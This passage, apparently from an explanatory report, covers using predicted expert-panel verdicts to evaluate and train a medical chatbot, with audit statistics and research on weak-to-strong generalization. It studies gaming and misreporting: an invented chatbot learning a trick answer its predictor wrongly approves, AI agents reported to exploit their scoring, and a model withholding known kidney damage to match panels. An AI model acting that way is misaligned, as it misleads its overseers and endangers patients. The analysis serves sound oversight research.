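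Panels could instead check the predictions that look most doubtful. They would find more mistakes per hour, but forecasters would then concentrate their effort on the answers they expected a panel to check.

*Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, a short forum post, argues that evaluators need to do little research of their own if the forecasters are well calibrated and share their evidence. An evaluator who finds new evidence may end up above or below the forecasters' estimate, but on average will match it. The extra research makes the forecasters' scores depend more on luck without changing what they should predict, so the evaluator could mainly check that they were calibrated. The post sets aside other uses of the new evidence, which matter a lot in a medical audit. If neither the forecasters nor the predictor had found the two later trials of the drug combination,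 a panel that read only their notes would call the answer sound, and the audit would count this as a success.

Christiano's 2014 betting proposal is a way to decide which disputes a judge should hear. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that the panel would call the drug combination unsound, and another gives 30%. The developer sells the first forecaster a ticket that pays 100 if the verdict is "unsound", and the second a ticket that pays 100 if it is "sound". Each forecaster thinks their ticket is worth 70, so both will pay 65 for it. The developer collects 130 and pays out 100 whatever the panel decides.

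Christiano suggests using the judge's time as the currency. If the tickets pay 100 expert-hours, the profit of 30 exactly covers the invented panel's deliberation. If the forecasters had said 52% and 48%, the developer could make at most 4% of the payout on each pair of tickets, so the tickets would have to pay 750 expert-hours to cover a deliberation. Few forecasters would stake that much on so small a difference, so the developer would use their odds without consulting the panel. Because the developer keeps the profit, the forecasters also do better if they settle a dispute themselves, perhaps by looking up the trial they disagree about. They can also bet on single claims within an argument, such as whether patients in a trial took a higher dose, so the panel need only hear the claims that remain in dispute.

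With bets, a developer can reserve expensive deliberation for answers on which the forecasters really disagree, but bets can't reveal an error that the forecasters share. If both forecasters had read only the well-known trial, both would expect the verdict "sound", neither would bet, and no panel would meet. The developer therefore also needs some random audits, which are as likely to select these answers as any others.

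### Correcting the predictor's average

Suppose the predictor calls 62% of the 5,600 answers that no panel has judged sound. On the 200 audit items, it and the panels compare as follows (all figures invented):

| | Panel: sound | Panel: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor: sound | 96 | 24 |
| Predictor: unsound | 8 | 72 |

The predictor classifies 60% of the audited answers as sound, while the panels judge 52% to be sound. It wrongly approves 12% of all audited answers and wrongly rejects 4%, so its approval rate is 8 percentage points too high.

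Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few trusted labels with many predictions. The method takes the average of the predictions on the unlabelled items and subtracts the average error measured on the labelled ones. Write f = 1 when the predictor calls an answer sound and v = 1 when the panel does. The corrected share of sound answers is

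mean of f over the 5,600 − mean of (f − v) over the 200 = 62% − 8% = 54%.

The corrected figure is slightly above the panels' own 52% because the audited items happened to be slightly worse than the rest. The predictor approved 60% of the audited items and 62% of the others.

The uncertainty has two sources, the 200 measured errors and the 5,600 predictions. A 95% confidence interval is

±1.96 × √(0.1536/200 + 0.2356/5,600) = ±5.6 percentage points,

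where 0.1536 is the variance of f − v and 0.2356 is the variance of f. With the audit verdicts alone, the estimate would be 52% ± 6.9 points. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for yes-or-no labels, the first variance is the total share of mistakes minus the square of their net effect, here 0.16 − 0.08². Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from how often the predictor is wrong, and adding more predictions would hardly reduce it.

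The method makes no assumptions about how the predictor works, but it requires that the audited and unaudited answers come from the same source and that the predictor was never trained on the audit verdicts. A poor predictor can also make the interval wider than the audit alone would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the predictions. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues, 2024) describes the weight as a discount, ranging from 1 for predictions that deserve full trust to 0 for predictions that should be ignored. In the invented audit, the best weight is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 53.4% ± 5.1 points.

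That is as precise as an audit of about 370 answers without predictions. The gain is large by the standards of this literature. When Boyeau and colleagues used GPT-4's labels to evaluate other models, the effective number of human labels rose by up to 50%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of this kind can more than double the effective number of labels. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. A developer evaluating a chatbot that is better than any available predictor should therefore expect to need at least half as many deliberations as an audit without a predictor.

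The correction also applies only to the average. Training uses individual labels, and the correction doesn't show which of them are wrong. In the audit, panels rejected 24 of the 120 answers that the predictor had labelled "sound". If the unaudited answers are similar, panels would reject about 700 of the 3,472 with that label.

For labelling, the more relevant figure is the predictor's 84% match with the panels on the audit items, give or take 5 points. The majority vote's 80% match in the earlier figures is within that range. A sharper comparison uses only the audit items where the predictor and the vote differ. If there were 24 of these, and the panels sided with the predictor on 16 and with the vote on 8, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. After 6,000 expert-hours of auditing, the developer still couldn't be confident that the predictor was better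 than the majority vote.

### How many answers to audit, and which

The developer can get more from the same verdicts by not dividing them into a training half and an audit half. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the same labelled items both to train a predictor and to correct it, and reports consistently more precise results than with a split. For example, the developer could train five predictors, each on 320 of the 400 verdicts, and measure each one's errors on the 80 left out of its training. If the predictors were no more accurate than before, the interval would shrink from ±5.6 to about ±4 points. However, this would leave no unused verdicts for checking a later version.

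Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews an evaluation needs. Kim objects to a common practice in which developers compare a model's ratings with a handful of expert ratings, find that agreement is high enough, and then drop the experts and rely on the model. In Kim's design, the expert ratings remain the quantity of interest and the model's ratings only supplement them. Suppose a study would need n* expert reviews without a model. With a model rating all N items, the number n that it needs satisfies

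1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − R²)],

where R² is the share of the variation in expert ratings that the model's ratings predict. If n* is 200, R² is 0.70 and the model rates 2,000 items, 65 expert reviews are enough.

The invented predictor is less accurate, with an R² of about 0.47. By the formula, using its predictions for the 5,800 answers outside the training set, 108 deliberations would give the same precision as 200 without them, saving 2,760 expert-hours. Labelling more answers could never reduce the number of deliberations below n*(1 − R²), which is 106. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot may overestimate R², leaving the study with too few reviews, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

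Kim also asks whether to review some groups of items more heavily. In one example, the model's R² is 0.8 on 500 items and 0.3 on another 500. Meeting the precision target takes at least 33 reviews in the first group and 61 in the second. Reviewing 150 and 45 instead takes about twice as many reviews and is no more precise. Compared with reviewing both groups at the same rate, the best split saved at most 12.9% of reviews in Kim's comparisons, and barely more than 2% when the model's accuracy differed only moderately between groups.

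Other work finds similarly modest savings from choosing which items to audit. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a rule that learns during the audit which items to send to people. It needed 10.4% fewer human labels than uniform auditing for the same precision. Choosing items on which a judge was uncertain did about as well as uniform auditing, and choosing items on which judges disagreed did markedly worse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) suggests that an audit concentrated on low-confidence outputs can underrepresent the mistakes a model makes confidently. A developer with a few hundred verdicts loses little by drawing audit items uniformly, and the results are easier to explain.

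A small audit also has too few verdicts to check many subgroups separately, so the overall figure could look fine even if the predictor did very badly on kidney disease. If the 200 answers cover 20 medical specialties equally, each has only ten verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary statistics when very few labels are available, and its software requires at least 15 labelled items before it reports anything.

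### Harder tests than a random sample

The developer can't interpret an agreement rate of 84% without knowing how often two panels agree with each other. Measuring this by repeating 50 of the deliberations with new panels would take 1,500 expert-hours. In the earlier invented figures, two panels agree on about 85% of answers, so the predictor is about as good a guide to a panel's verdict as a second panel would be. A perfect predictor, which always gave the most likely verdict, would reach 92%.

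The predictor's errors lean towards approval. When two panels following the same procedure disagree, either is equally likely to be the one that said "sound". The predictor chose "sound" in 24 of its 32 disagreements with the panels, and a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The developer could require a higher estimated probability before labelling an answer "sound", but audit items used to choose that threshold could no longer be used to test the predictor.

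A random audit also can't show whether the predictor would be right about deliberations longer than the ones it learned from. To find out, the developer could train it on verdicts reached after one hour and test it on verdicts reached after a week. With a panel of five physicians, a one-hour verdict takes 5 expert-hours and a verdict after a 40-hour week takes 200, so 200 training verdicts would take 1,000 expert-hours and 30 test verdicts would take 6,000. The predictor would need the length of the deliberation as an input, and its training data would need some ten-minute and one-hour verdicts on the same answers, so that it could learn how opinions change as people get more time.

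The natural baseline is to copy the one-hour verdict. If a week of work reverses 20% of the one-hour verdicts, copying them scores 80%, and the 30 test answers contain only about six reversals. A predictor that correctly predicted three of these and no false reversals would score 90%, just three answers better than the baseline. A test this small could reveal a predictor that fails completely, but it could hardly confirm that one partly works. Even a clear success would support only a cautious guess about a month-long deliberation. The test is still worth running if the developer intends to describe the predictions as what experts would think after long reflection, because without it that description rests only on the hope that the predictor extrapolates well.

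The test on held-out topics matters because agreement can vary widely between kinds of judgment. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (1 is perfect) across 21 aspects of empathic communication. If agreement drops from 84% to 70% on held-out kidney cases, the predictor has probably learned facts about particular drugs rather than how panels weigh evidence. It could still label more answers of the kinds it trained on, but the developer should hold new deliberations before using it on an unfamiliar specialty.

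### Why an audit expires once training starts

All of these tests use answers that the chatbot wrote before it was trained with the predicted verdicts as its reward. Training changes the chatbot's answers and can make the ones that the predictor wrongly approves more common.

The audit above is consistent with the following invented breakdown of the chatbot's original answers. Of these answers, 52% are sound, and the predictor approves 92.3% of them. Another 47% are unsound in ordinary ways, and it approves 23.4% of those. The last 1% all cite a famous trial that doesn't apply to the patient, and the predictor approves every one, though the panel would reject them all. Together these produce the audit's 60% approval rate, with 12% of all answers wrongly approved.

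In each round of training, the chatbot writes many answers and learns to imitate the ones the predictor approved. The share of each kind of answer therefore changes in proportion to its approval rate.

| Rounds of training | Predictor calls sound | Panel would call sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 93% | 91% |
| 50 | 96% | 49% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 2% |

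At first the training works very well, because most of the answers the predictor scores low are unsound. After a few rounds almost no ordinary bad answers are left, and the chatbot can score higher only by using the trick. The predictor's score never falls, so a developer who watched only that score would keep training and end up with a chatbot that is nearly always wrong.

The original audit gave almost no warning. A sample of 200 answers would contain two of the trick answers on average, with a 13% chance of containing none, and two more wrong approvals among 24 wouldn't stand out. The audit correctly measured the predictor's errors on the answers the chatbot was writing at the time. Applying the old correction later makes things worse, because it makes the result seem more reliable than it is. After 50 rounds, subtracting the original 8 points from 96% gives 88%, but the panels would approve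 only 49%.

A real chatbot wouldn't follow this table exactly, because developers usually penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour, and the table makes the extreme assumption that the trick always wins approval. But quality would still eventually fall if the predictor approved trick answers only slightly more often than sound ones, though it would take longer.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides direct evidence that a judge's error rates don't carry over from one model's answers to another's. Fiedler tested how well AI judges recognised correct answers when two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions. The measure was Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right from wrong. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.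 In one case, correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates for just one of them led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler's models had not been trained against the judges, so the error rates could well change more for a chatbot that had.

A predictor can also wrongly penalize a chatbot that has become more accurate than it is. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that grades models by comparing their answers with its own. If the models get right everything the judge gets right, plus some further questions, the judge ranks them in exactly the reverse of their true order, because it marks each extra correct answer as a mistake. In the medical case, a chatbot might learn about the two later trials while the predictor still relied on the famous one. Training would then teach the chatbot to recommend the drug combination again.

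The developer should keep auditing the chatbot's latest answers as training changes it. Fifty new deliberations take 1,500 expert-hours and give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. In the invented example, a check after 20 rounds of training would look reassuring, with panels approving about 91% of answers. A check after 50 rounds would find panels rejecting half of them, a change too large to be chance. The developer should schedule checks by how far the chatbot's answers have moved rather than by the calendar, and stop training when the panels' approval stops rising, regardless of the predictor's score.

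The developer can also train a better predictor on the new verdicts, but can't then use them to audit it. To check whether an update is more accurate, the developer needs panel verdicts only for answers on which the old and new versions disagree, since they are equally accurate where they agree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) develops this approach for model updates in general. Its method allows an auxiliary model to favor disagreements that look suspicious, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of selection and the selection happens before labeling. If the auxiliary model is biased or out of date, the developer wastes some labels, but the statistical guarantee still holds.

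### Verdicts that nobody will observe

An audit needs at least some real verdicts, but the developer may never get one from a month-long inquiry by twenty specialists or a panel with access to unpublished patient data. Researchers who study forecasting face the same difficulty with questions whose answers won't be known for a century and questions about what would have happened under a different policy. They have tried to get around it by paying people to predict other people's answers.

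In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong track records, split them into two independent groups, and pay each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

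Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose outcomes could be checked. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against the outcome, or to a control group with no reward for accuracy. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. In a second study, top forecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The researchers say the resulting ranking of policies holds up in hindsight, but there is no direct measurement of those effects to check it against.

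The first study is good evidence that the incentive makes people try, at least when they are forecasters who take accuracy seriously, but the incentive doesn't guarantee effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They might all research the question and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by changing only their own answer. One participant whom the others know to be diligent rules out the lazy outcomes, provided everyone also believes that careful research leads to the same answer. That belief is often false on questions where experts disagree.

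Knowledge that only one person has creates a more serious problem for the drug combination question. Suppose a physician finds the two later trials and thinks there is a 20% chance that a month-long inquiry would call the answer sound. People who haven't read the trials say 80%. If each of the five members of the other team has a 10% chance of finding them, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the whole team misses them. A physician paid by squared distance from that team's median would do best to report about 55%, far above the 20% she believes. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. With 50 members, the chance that everyone misses the trials falls to 0.5%. But this assumes that they search independently, and fifty physicians who rely on the same database might all miss a trial that it doesn't list.

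*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) changes the order of reporting so that participants gain from using their private knowledge. They give their probabilities one after another, and after each report there is a fixed chance that the market ends. The market pays all but a few participants according to how well their reports match the final one. It uses the same logarithmic rule as the training loss for vote shares, so participants do best to report what they expect the final figure to be. The final participant can learn from the earlier reports, so the final report serves as a better-informed stand-in for the truth. The physician who found the trials now has a reason to report 20%, as long as she expects later participants to take her report seriously.

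That condition may not hold. A report of 20% with no explanation, after several of 80%, could look like a mistake. If the others move only halfway towards it, she would earn more by reporting something nearer 50%. Letting participants attach their evidence would help, because the others could then read the trials themselves. But neither mechanism can supply evidence that no participant has, so if nobody finds the later trials, everyone can agree on 80% and collect full payment.

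Language models would make cheap participants, but reciprocal scoring would reward copies of one model for predicting each other almost perfectly, shared errors included.

A developer can test either mechanism on known verdicts before using it to predict verdicts the developer will never see. The 200 audited answers would work for this test if the participants hadn't seen the panels' verdicts. If a group couldn't predict what five physicians conclude in six hours, there would be little reason to trust its prediction of what twenty specialists would conclude in a month.

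## Judging whether the model surpasses the panel

An audit counts every disagreement with a panel as the predictor's mistake, so it can't show that the predictor is more accurate than the panel. In the invented audit, the predictor and the panels disagreed on 32 of 200 answers. Suppose the panels were right about the medicine on 180 of the 200, or 90%. If they were right in all 32 disagreements, the predictor was right on 148 answers, or 74%. If the predictor was right every time a panel was wrong, it was right on 188, or 94%. The developer needs evidence from outside the panel to find out where in this range the predictor falls.

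### Four claims and their ceilings

"Better than the experts" can mean better than one expert, the panel vote, the deliberated verdict, or any verdict people could reach. A calculation with new invented figures shows how much these standards can differ.

Suppose five experts answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is then right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%.

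Now suppose that everyone gets 15% of the questions wrong, perhaps because a famous trial had a misleading result, and that each expert is right 70% of the time on the other 85%. The majority's accuracy falls to 0.85 × 84%, or about 71%. Twenty-five voters would reach about 83.5%, but adding more voters can't raise accuracy above 85%. If new evidence resolves two thirds of the misleading questions, everyone still gets 5% of the questions wrong, and the limit rises to 95%.

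| | One expert | Majority of five | Limit with unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick votes | 59.5% | 71% | 85% |
| Votes after the new evidence | 66.5% | 79.5% | 95% |

The second row assumes that the experts are as careless as before on questions that don't mislead them. On these figures, a model that is right 75% of the time beats each expert and the panel vote, but not the vote after the new evidence. A model that learned only from quick votes could in principle reach 85% and beat the later vote too, while still being wrong on every question that misleads the experts. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this, so it helps to score the misleading questions separately, such as those where a panel overturned a clear majority.

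To show that a model is better than one expert, the developer can score both against the majority vote of other experts. This takes little effort, but it gives the model credit for repeating the other experts' shared errors. The developer can't show that the model is better than the majority vote this way, because the vote would always get a perfect score when measured against itself. The developer can instead score the model and the vote against verdicts reached through deliberation, if there is reason to think those verdicts are more accurate than the vote.

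Showing that the predictor beats the deliberated verdict requires evidence that the panel didn't have, such as a laboratory test, a patient's outcome or a later trial. In the invented audit, the developer would need to know the truth about the 32 disputed answers. The predictor would have to be right on at least 23 of them for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

No test can establish that a model's verdict is better than any that people could reach, since someone could always propose a longer deliberation with more evidence. If people eventually learn that the model was right, they have reached the same verdict themselves, only later. The claim makes more sense with a limit on information and time, such as "from the papers available this year". Even then, the developer can show only that the model beat the best panel anyone tried.

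### A model trained on scans it never received

The clearest historical case of a model surpassing experts comes from eye screening. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, studied swelling at the centre of the retina, a major cause of vision loss in people with diabetes. Doctors diagnose it with a three-dimensional scan that measures the retina's thickness. Scanners are too expensive for most screening programmes, so graders look for fatty deposits in ordinary photographs instead. These deposits are a poor guide, since in one study the researchers cite, only 42% of patients with them had swelling on a scan.

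The researchers collected photographs and scans of the same eyes at a hospital in Bangkok. Two doctors, supervised by retina specialists, measured retinal thickness on the scans, and 250 micrometres or more counted as swelling. The model trained on 6,039 photographs with these labels, but not on the scans.

On 1,033 further photographs, the model caught 85% of the eyes with swelling (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 80% of the others (its specificity). Three retina specialists who graded the same photographs caught 82% to 85% but cleared only 45% to 50%. Among 1,000 such eyes, about 272 would have swelling. The model would catch 231 and raise 146 false alarms. A specialist who caught 84% and cleared 45% would catch 228 and raise 400 false alarms.

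The model beat only experts who didn't have the scan. The scan reading was the standard, so a doctor with the scan was right by definition, and the model disagreed with that doctor on 19% of the eyes. The adjudicated eye grades described earlier come from experts who look longer at the same photograph, whereas the scan-based labels contained information that no specialist had managed to get from the photograph.

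The photographs nevertheless contained that information. When the researchers trained the model only on the area within one optic-disc diameter of the retina's centre, it did about as well as with the whole photograph. Specialists already look at that area, but nobody knows which of its features the model relied on. Specialists might also improve if they practised on thousands of photographs with the scan results attached, but the study didn't test this.

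The results were weaker on a second set of 990 photographs from American patients. The model caught 57% of the eyes with swelling and correctly cleared 91% of the others, while trained graders caught 55% and cleared 79%. Only about 77 of these eyes had swelling, so the difference in sensitivity is one or two eyes. The model's main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms, about 82 compared with the graders' 192. The second set used another camera, another scanner and a different definition of swelling, so it is fairer to compare the model with the graders within each set than to compare results across the two sets.

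In both comparisons, the researchers set the model's threshold so that its sensitivity matched the human graders', but a clinic would have to fix the threshold in advance. The patients also had more advanced disease than a typical screening population, and the researchers call for tests in ordinary screening programmes.

The invented developer is attempting something similar, using the two later trials in place of the scan. But a photograph of a swollen retina records the swelling, whereas a patient's question about two drugs contains no information about what a later trial found. A predictor can learn which kinds of recommendations panels tend to overturn. But to identify this particular combination as harmful, it must have learned about the trials, or something equivalent, from its other training data.

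### Averaging out the experts' mistakes

A model can also beat experts when it learns only from their flawed judgments. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only players rated up to some cap. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of around 1500.

They did so only when the researchers had them choose the most probable move almost every time, a setting called low temperature. If a model instead chooses each move as often as the players did, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them, as Zhang and colleagues prove. Choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote, in which the other players' sensible moves outvote one player's blunder.

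The same reasoning applies to the experts who are right 70% of the time. Given enough votes, an ideal model learns that an expert has a 70% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly. If it answers at random in that proportion, it gets 70% of the ordinary questions right, but if it always gives the more likely answer, it gets all of them right. That second approach gets every misleading question wrong, so its overall accuracy is 85%, the same as that of unlimited voters. In practice each question has only five votes, and the model has to make up for the missing votes by learning from similar questions.

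The chess model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the data were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random blunders, but random blunders don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000 players. In common positions, the stronger group's moves did vary less. This is a bad sign for expert panels, since highly trained people may make few random mistakes that a model could average out. The researchers also stress that their models removed errors, and that they have no evidence the models produced solutions a human expert couldn't have devised.

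*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this *skill denoising* and distinguishes it from two other ways a model can surpass the experts. The researchers trained a small language model on statements by simulated experts about a fictional world. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. Because the errors were random, they rarely coincided, and the right answer was still the most common one.

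Real experts often share misconceptions. A model can still surpass them through *skill selection*, if experts speak more often about what they know. For two experts *a* and *b*, this requires

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0,

where r is how well an expert answers a question, g is the share of the training data on that question that comes from that expert, and the average runs over all questions. The invented developer draws each panel at random from a pool, so every physician has the same expected share on every topic, and the left side is zero. Random selection protects the panel from a biased organiser, but it also removes this route to better labels. Recording each voter's specialty would restore some of it, because the predictor could learn to give a kidney specialist's vote more weight on kidney questions.

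In *skill generalization*, the model combines knowledge that is spread across several experts. One physician might know that drug A slows the body's removal of drug B, and another might know that drug B is dangerous at high levels. A model that learned both facts could conclude that the combination is unsafe. It could then be more accurate than a panel vote, but physicians who discuss the case can also combine the two facts.

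### Strong models with weak teachers

Averaging doesn't use anything the model knew beforehand, although a large language model may already know more about a question than the people labelling it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a similar situation by having a small model stand in for the human labellers. They trained a much larger model only on the small model's labels, errors included. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

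(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here the ceiling is the performance of the same large model trained on correct labels.

On standard language tasks, a GPT-4-family model taught by a model at about GPT-2's level typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers, even when the teacher disagreed, raised this to nearly 80%. On predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

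Suppose a panel vote is right 71% of the time and a model trained on correct answers would be right 91% of the time. A model that recovered 80% of the gap would be right 87% of the time, compared with 81% if it recovered half and 73% if it recovered 10%. Of these tasks, predicting preferences is the closest to the invented developer's, so without further improvements, 73% is the safest figure to plan with.

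The student can surpass its teacher because the labels mainly indicate which task to do, and the student already knows something about how to do it. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors, even though they were trained to match every label. But surpassing the teacher depends on incomplete training, because, as Burns and colleagues point out, a student that perfectly fitted unlimited labels would reproduce the teacher exactly. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data.

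Using correct labels to choose the best time to stop training recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks. The researchers call this cheating because their student models weren't supposed to have any correct labels. A developer who trains on panel votes could legitimately set aside some deliberated verdicts to decide when to stop, as long as those verdicts are not in the audit sample.

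Later theory explains some of these gains and why they are hard to rely on. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations assume that the student has more capacity than its teacher, that its training discourages complicated fits more strongly, or that training stops early. In the mathematical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a model trained on biased labels doesn't reach the truth even with unlimited data. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still fall short of models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can derail training when the questions change. A medical panel would produce such labels when it voted unanimously for a wrong answer.

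Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse simple linear models with several teachers, which is closer to a panel. A student learns the teachers' errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers each have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The experts' accuracy therefore doesn't determine the accuracy of a model that learns from them.

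They also prove that disagreements among teachers give no information about the error the teachers have in common. They construct two situations with the same inputs and the same teacher answers, but a student does better than its teacher in one and worse in the other. Without correct labels, no method is guaranteed to tell the two apart more often than a coin flip would. Their proofs cover only linear models, but it would be surprising if language models were easier to judge without correct labels.

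A recent success also depended on having answers to check against. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an attempt to improve these methods on two small Qwen models, using chat data. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. AI agents running on Claude then worked for another five days, about 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. In its technical account, Anthropic reports that the agents also exploited the scoring in unexpected ways, and concludes that such automated research suits problems whose outcomes a computer can grade. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement disappeared in production. A medical developer has no automatic score to work towards, and so cannot realistically expect to recover 97%.

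### When the best prediction is the panel's mistake

Weak-to-strong training succeeds when the student does not imitate its teacher. Training on predicted verdicts, however, aims to make the model match the panel's conclusions, which is a problem when the model knows more than the panel would ever find out.

Suppose a model has inferred from thousands of chemistry papers that a drug combination damages kidneys, although no trial has reported it. Every panel that follows the developer's procedure would search the literature, find only favourable trials and conclude "sound". Training rewards the model for predicting that verdict, so it learns to answer "sound" and leave out the kidney damage. In the 2018 experiment, the clairvoyant model that always gave the correct answer did badly for the same reason.

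Burns and colleagues call a model that behaves this way a *human simulator*. The term comes from a 2022 report by Christiano and others on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned even when people can't check it. Burns and colleagues treat a human simulator as a failure of training, but here the developer has asked for one, with simulated humans who are better informed than the real ones. If the panels' limit is 95% and the model has learned the right answer to 98% of the questions, a model that predicts the panels perfectly will still be right on only 95%.

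One reply is to improve the panel. If an assistant could show the physicians the chemistry behind its conclusion, their verdict would change, and so would the correct prediction. HCH is based on repeating such improvements. Improving the panel helps only when people can check the argument in the time they have, and it doesn't help if the physicians share a systematic error of the kind that debate can exploit.

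Another reply is that people's mistakes may be harder for a model to learn than the truth. The finding that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors supports this. But Burns and colleagues expect models to copy more errors from human labels, because future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say. Their students had never learned to imitate small models, whereas a language model trained on a great deal of physicians' writing may easily reproduce physicians' mistakes. The students' original training data also probably included human answers to many of the test tasks, which would make their abilities easier to bring out than knowledge no human has written down.

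Developers could also try training without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method for training a language model on its own labels, which an algorithm chooses so that they fit together. The method matched training on the benchmarks' reference labels and beat training on crowdworkers' labels at checking solutions to school maths problems, judging whether statements are true, and comparing chatbot responses. It also beat training on human labels on tasks where models far outperform people. This is direct evidence that human performance doesn't set a fixed limit on what a trained model can achieve, at least for abilities that the model already has.

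*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the supervision in such methods comes from the model's original training, which indicates which answers are plausible together. If so, these methods may inherit mistakes that are consistent across the literature. If a thousand papers repeat the conclusion of one misleading trial, they are still coherent with each other. These methods could therefore help with the chemistry example, where the evidence is in the training data, but fail on a medical consensus that is wrong.

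The ceiling also depends more on how well the panel judges answers than on how well it writes them. People can often judge work they couldn't have produced, so a chatbot trained to maximize the panel's predicted approval may write better answers than any panel member. But it can't earn approval for a correct plan that the panel would reject.

### Tests with known answers

Developers can study some of these questions on tasks where the answers are known. In *sandwiching*, a proposal that Burns and colleagues trace to Cotra and Bowman, non-experts answer hard questions with an AI system's help, and experts score the results. The experts don't help the non-experts, so their own answers can stand in for the truth.

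For example, newly qualified doctors and a panel of kidney specialists could separately judge the same 200 answers about kidney disease. Suppose the doctors match the specialists on 65% of the answers when working alone and 80% with the assistant, while a second specialist panel matches the first on 90%. The assistant has then closed 60% of the gap (15 of 25 percentage points). The first study by Recchia and colleagues was similar but used answer keys instead of specialists. People in that study improved with a model's help but stayed less accurate than the model alone.

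Sandwiching can reveal a bad procedure with little effort. If an assistant misleads newly qualified doctors, the developer has little reason to trust it with senior ones. A good result is harder to interpret, because the developer wants to know what happens when the specialists themselves need help and nobody can score them. The test also counts an error as correct if the specialists share it.

Some questions are too broad for any one expert but not for several. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking specialists only what they can rule out. A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still know that it isn't a heart disease. For each multiple-choice question, the developer picks one option at random and asks the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. If each question has K options, and the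 model avoids the ruled-out option on a share q of the questions where the specialist says no, an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy on them is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option that the specialist ruled out. A model that picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time is therefore wrong on about 3 × 10% = 30% of the questions and right on about 70%. Ruling out one option provides less information than giving a full answer, and at 70% accuracy it takes almost four such judgments to match the precision of one full answer.

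The method assumes that the specialists are right about their own fields. If they are, the developer can show that a model is better than any single expert on questions that no single expert can answer, but not that it is better than the specialists together, who could find the answer by going through the options one by one.

The developer can compare a model with the panel's deliberated verdict on questions that later evidence has settled. They could collect treatments that a large trial has since shown to work or not, give a panel and the model only the evidence published before the trial, and score both against the result. Past clinical guidelines could replace some of the panels, since committees wrote many of them after reviewing the evidence. But a committee's procedure differs from the developer's, so beating the guidelines wouldn't show that the model beats the panel.

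The trial results must not be in the model's training data, or a high score may reflect memory rather than judgment. Physicians may also remember a famous result. The questions settled by large trials are also unrepresentative, because researchers tend to run these trials on treatments they have reason to doubt and can afford to test.

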